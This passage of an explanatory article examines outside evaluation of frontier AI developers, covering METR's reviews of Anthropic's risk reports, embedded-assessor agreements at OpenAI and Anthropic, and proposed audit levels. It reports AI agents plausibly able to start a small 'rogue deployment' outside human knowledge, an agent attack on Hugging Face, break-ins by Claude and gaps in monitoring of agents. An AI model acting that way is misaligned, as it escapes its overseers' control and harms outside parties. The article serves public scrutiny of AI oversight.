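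METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which is just short of doubling it. But Anthropic's rule, in Cotra's summary, requires only that progress has doubled and that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks the company has crossed that threshold.

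METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a list of what it had seen but couldn't discuss, including forecasts, estimates of progress in training methods and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't see the analysis behind its finding that no obvious bottleneck would stop a further acceleration.

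Anthropic had a serious reason for the redactions, since publishing a faster way to train AI could add to the danger being assessed. But METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently, but no other outside expert can examine it. Mowshowitz regrets the redactions but accepts them as necessary to get the assessment at all, and thinks Congress should demand the full version.

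Cotra, who had not seen the redacted evidence, tried to check whether the estimate fits with other facts. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the training methods. If computing power grows at its old rate, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If those matter equally, researchers have to do four to nine times as much work as before (the squares of two and three). New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settled on a very uncertain figure of about ten times as much.

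Anthropic's staff informally estimated that AI speeds up their work about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. This agreement is weak evidence because Cotra's inputs are rough guesses and METR had argued in May that people are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work.

Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this, so the cancellation isn't evidence of a bad result. But the check would have revealed more than anything else in the plan about whether the company's use of resources matched its stated priorities.

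### Four companies at once

METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together in a pilot project that led to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public. It then wrote the joint report, which the companies had no right to block.

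METR assessed whether AI agents used inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that limit to weaken substantially in the coming months.

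This conclusion was less reassuring than those METR had reached about sabotage by single models, but it doesn't contradict them, because a small rogue deployment that staff can find and shut down doesn't necessarily lead to a catastrophe. Two months before July's attack on Hugging Face, METR had warned that agents might act without permission, though it had not predicted the attack itself.

METR also reported that outside tests of how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents found gaps. OpenAI says it has since fixed some of them.

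### Corrected wording and changed conduct

Set side by side, the verdicts on Anthropic's four arguments agree about the risk and differ increasingly about the reasoning.

| METR's review | Anthropic's claim | METR on the conclusion | METR on the argument | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4 and 4.1 is very low | Agreed | Mostly adequate | Anthropic revised the report, including passages on training pressure |
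| March 2026 | Sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 is very low | Agreed | Several weak supporting claims | Anthropic revised the report, settling two significant issues |
| May 2026 | Risk from automated research is very low | Agreed, because of outside evidence | Inadequate | METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey |
| November 2026 | Risk is low, and AI has not yet doubled the pace of research | Agreed on the risk, but thought the threshold plausibly crossed | Public wording less informative than it could have been | No revision known |

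Anthropic may have been right about the risk each time. Its models have not caused a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence, because one would have been unlikely even if the risk had been several times higher than the company thought. The disagreements about reasoning are more informative, and they suggest that a reader of the company's own reports would have been roughly right about the danger but too confident in how well Anthropic had supported its conclusions.

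More often than not, METR discovered errors by asking a question that led Anthropic's staff to look and find the problem. The mistake about training pressure and the missing survey answer both came out this way. METR rarely discovered errors by measuring something again, as the second team of pollution inspectors did in Gujarat, so its checks depended on honest answers. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power each model had effectively used than the last, and it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations with the five employees.

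Almost all of Anthropic's known changes after these reviews were edits to text. Accurate text matters because governments and competitors rely on it, but rewriting a paragraph is easy for a company. METR published its first three reviews after the models were in public use, so none of those reviews could have delayed a release.

Many of METR's recommendations would take real work, such as designing harder tests of what models can do and finding out how often models recognise that they are being tested. There are a few signs of progress. In May, METR suggested tracking measures such as the efficiency of training methods, and by August Anthropic was considering several indicators of its own pace. But Anthropic was already watching for acceleration in February, so METR may have had little influence. While reviewing the Opus 4 report, METR also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training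 pressure on models' reasoning. Anthropic suggested steps in that direction for future models, and METR called those steps promising.

The clearest change in conduct came from METR's separate inquiry into the break-ins by Claude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that preparing records for the inquiry led the company to find a fourth break-in and run a far wider search.

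Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers that let evaluators in, and most of it comes from one developer. When Anthropic's August report appeared, Mowshowitz noted that the trust that helps oversee the company had not used its power to request an outside review. Anthropic now has the longest public list of corrected mistakes, partly because it invited someone to look for them. A developer that lets no evaluators in has no such list, though its reports may well contain worse errors. The joint report on four companies has the same problem. METR let participants leave at any point without telling the public, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew.

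## What limits the independence of outside evaluators

METR found many of Anthropic's errors by asking questions and getting honest answers, so outsiders' findings depend heavily on the terms of their access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Evaluators had already worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But the team that METR and Redwood Research sent to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were also so many records that the team had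 to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

### The agreements compared

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace in its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights than METR.

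OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November:

- *Apollo Research*, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, planned to send six people for four months.
- *METR* would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. The two also agreed provisionally on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
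- *Transluce*, a non-profit research lab, would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating.
- *Goodfire*, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, would help to monitor and debug training.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff Transluce sends |
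| Who pays? | METR takes no fee, but has used free tokens (units of AI use) from Anthropic | Transluce takes no fee, and OpenAI covers its computing and equipment |
| What may it see? | Internal tools, with access that Anthropic calls "employee-like" | Selected models, tests and records, but not the company's internal Slack messages |
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic cancelled one planned check during METR's eleven-week project | OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more access. METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
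| Who may redact? | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic could withdraw access, according to one critic | The Apollo and Transluce pilots have fixed lengths, and OpenAI decides whether to give them more access later |

Both companies picked their own evaluators, so these arrangements lack the random assignment used in the Gujarat experiment. A developer that approves each evaluator can reasonably screen for security risks, but it can also turn away evaluators it finds difficult.

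METR and Transluce do not charge developers a fee, but they still need access, which only the developers can give. A pollution auditor who loses one factory can find another, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and an evaluator they all refuse has little left to evaluate. The risk of losing access could therefore influence evaluators much as the risk of losing clients influenced the auditors in Gujarat.

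Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weak check on what the company tells the public.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz is glad OpenAI picked credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but thinks the programme falls short of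 Altman's promise.

### What the evaluators may publish

Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though it will study at least one. This is a serious restriction because the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. If Transluce found the same tendency in another unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public.

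Apollo Research has a different problem, with things it learns in conversation. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo couldn't publish that unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. The rule is reasonable in that the engineer may be wrong, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true and embarrassing fact out of the report when no log exists. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

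OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars it from redacting a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but OpenAI can still redact an unfavourable sentence if it is confidential. If Transluce thinks OpenAI has redacted too much, it can complain to its contact at the company, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, but the final decision stays with OpenAI and its foundation.

OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before publishing their findings, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly do this so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is repaired. But if the delay is long, the public could learn about a fault only after the model has been on sale for months.

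The most useful protection in these agreements may be the evaluators' right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. METR used a similar right when it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers who know that information is missing can be less confident in the conclusions, but they can't tell which way it would change them.

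### Why developers want limits

Developers have three main reasons for secrecy. Details of how they train models are valuable to competitors. Knowledge of a developer's defences could help thieves steal a model, and some test results could help people misuse one. Anthropic argues that it can reconcile secrecy with accountability by showing sensitive material to evaluators, who then publish reasoned conclusions about it.

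Outside evaluators can themselves be a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and later probed its public systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it has held confidential information about four leading developers at once, which would make it an attractive target for a capable spy agency.

Charnock and colleagues accept that evaluators who work inside a company will come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, restricting what they take home and making them wait before joining a competitor. They also point out that a developer can guard sensitive material better in its own offices than after sending it elsewhere, so security is a reason to embed evaluators as well as to restrict them.

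Developers also worry that evaluators will uncover wrongdoing that leads to lawsuits or bad publicity. Arlen identified the same problem in companies that monitor their own staff. This worry explains why a developer would want the right to redact, but it doesn't give the public a reason to accept that right.

Most of these concerns are better reasons to limit what evaluators publish than to limit what they see. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend giving evaluators the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess similar risks. The developer would also have to provide any further information the evaluators asked for or give them a specific reason for refusing.

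### Employees who talk to evaluators

In early October the press reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) traces the story to *The Wall Street Journal*, which said the dismissals were over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

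OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called the conduct a significant breach of trust and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

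The researchers denied mishandling information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him, verbally but not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked.

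OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have passed on something he should not have. The effect on other employees is much the same whoever is right. In an open letter, the three warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and if they are, evaluators will learn less from them.

The letter also raised the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting outside evaluators. OpenAI did not end the work, and it announced a new agreement with METR about five weeks later. But under the November terms, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and a list of approved contacts may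 reassure those on it that they are allowed to talk. But the company chooses whom the evaluators hear from first, and an employee with something damaging to report may not want the company to know about the conversation.

### Apollo's dispute over scope

Apollo had argued in September that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development (*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, 2026). Its agreement with OpenAI seemed to address this. Apollo would examine four claims:

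1. Training did not encourage models to subvert human control.
2. Strong tests do not provoke such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). He added that OpenAI was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while the two sides were still talking.

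Chen's reply is consistent with a narrow first stage that widens later. But OpenAI's announcement had promised broader access even in the first stage, including to selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine part of the first claim but would have little evidence on the third, which concerns how models behaved in everyday use. Nightingale concluded that the access was not enough to assess the four claims. Talks were continuing on 5 December.

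A narrow scope makes even an honest report weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI's models have a serious fault of the kind Apollo looks for. Suppose also that evaluators who can look everywhere would find such a fault, if it exists, 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the reader should lower the estimate to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.84). If they can look in only a quarter of the places where the fault might be, they would find it 20% of the time, and a clean report should lower the estimate only to about 17% (0.16 ÷ 0.96). A headline saying that independent experts had found no problem would be true in both cases.

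The dispute also shows how little an evaluator can do when it disagrees with its host. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had called the right to explain its conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement, and within three weeks Apollo needed to speak out. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had accepted the pilot despite stating that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Refusing would have been more consistent with that standard, but the public might then have learned nothing about the disagreement.

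### Whether METR is too close to Anthropic

The writer SE Gyges attacked the choice of METR soon after Amodei's promise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the question with a flat no, for four reasons:

- *Social ties.* METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks that METR would probably have to step aside under the rules that apply to accountants.
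- *Size.* METR has about 35 employees, and Anthropic has thousands.
- *Money.* METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. It also received $10m from a programme at RAND that was funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.
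- *Authority.* Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

The point about authority is the strongest, and it would apply to any evaluator a developer invited in. The argument about money is weaker. Gyges suspects that Coefficient's grant to RAND was always meant for METR, but acknowledges having no proof. METR raised commitments of about $71m in the six months to August 2026, so one $10m grant would not make it dependent on a single donor. According to Bot Mutiny, most of the tokens METR used during its eleven weeks at Anthropic went to analysing data.

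METR's published record makes it unlikely that it simply protects Anthropic. It called the evidence in one risk report inadequate, and it thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed a threshold when Anthropic said it had not. But every time, it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic may have been right each time, or two groups of people who know each other and think alike may have made the same mistake. Moore and colleagues' experiments suggest that METR's staff might not notice such a bias in themselves.

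METR has also rejected the role that Gyges accuses it of failing to fill. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it never intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. Readers should probably not treat its reviews as audits or meaningful oversight.

One remedy would be to add people from outside METR's circle, so that evaluators don't all share the same friends and donors. Accenture could supply far more people, but a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI has commercial interests. Because expertise is scarce, the people best able to examine a frontier developer have often worked for one or hope to.

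### Reviewing whether a company keeps its own rules

*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) proposes a more limited task for outsiders, which is to check whether a developer is following its own published framework. It describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of this review, which differ in who does it, what the reviewer can see, how much the public learns and how the findings affect the developer's decisions.

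Such a review would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, where OpenAI judged its own compliance. Its scope would also be harder to narrow partway through, because anyone can read the framework and list what the reviewer should have covered.

Readers of a favourable review could conclude that the developer had kept its promises, but not that the promises were good enough. Like California's law, such reviews could also lead developers to promise less.

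Developers may also appoint their own reviewers, even when a compliance review is compulsory. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party each year for an independent compliance audit.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a system of frontier AI auditing in which auditors would test a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with outside standards. Each audit would have one of four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence readers can place in it. The first is close to the outside testing that developers already allow, and the fourth is meant to be strong enough to support an international treaty.

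The table applies the levels to an invented claim by a developer, "We monitor every AI agent that our staff use."

| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader could roughly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They test particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company provides | The company was monitoring the agents it showed the auditors |
| 2 | They see more confidential evidence and rely less on the company's word | The claim matched the company's records, unless somebody hid or altered them |
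| 3 | They have deeper access for longer | The claim probably held between inspections, and a selective account would probably have come to light |
| 4 | They check continuously, with methods designed to withstand deception | The claim is probably true even if the company wanted to mislead the auditors |

Transluce's six-week pilot looks like the first level. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come closer to the second, because METR examined much internal data, though it still depended on honest answers. Nobody has yet audited a frontier developer at the fourth level, which would require tamper-detection tools that may not exist.

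Labeling audits by level would make vague promises easier to compare. Under the White House accord, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December, but a company could meet that deadline with an audit at any level. If OpenAI had promised Apollo a second-level audit of four named claims, outsiders could have more easily checked whether it was delivering one.

No audit can settle a question that nobody knows how to answer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are discussing audits that the science can't yet support. Companies rarely make structured claims about risk that an outsider could prove wrong, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Auditors can check which agents a company monitors, but even the most thorough audit of a claim that a model is safe might establish only that the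 company had honestly reported some inconclusive tests.

A higher level also doesn't by itself determine who appoints the auditors or what happens when a company ignores them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and take serious concerns to the board, or to a government body if the company's own governance fails. Governments can already inspect nuclear plants, banks and meat producers without an invitation. The European Commission's powers under the AI Act are the closest equivalent for frontier AI.
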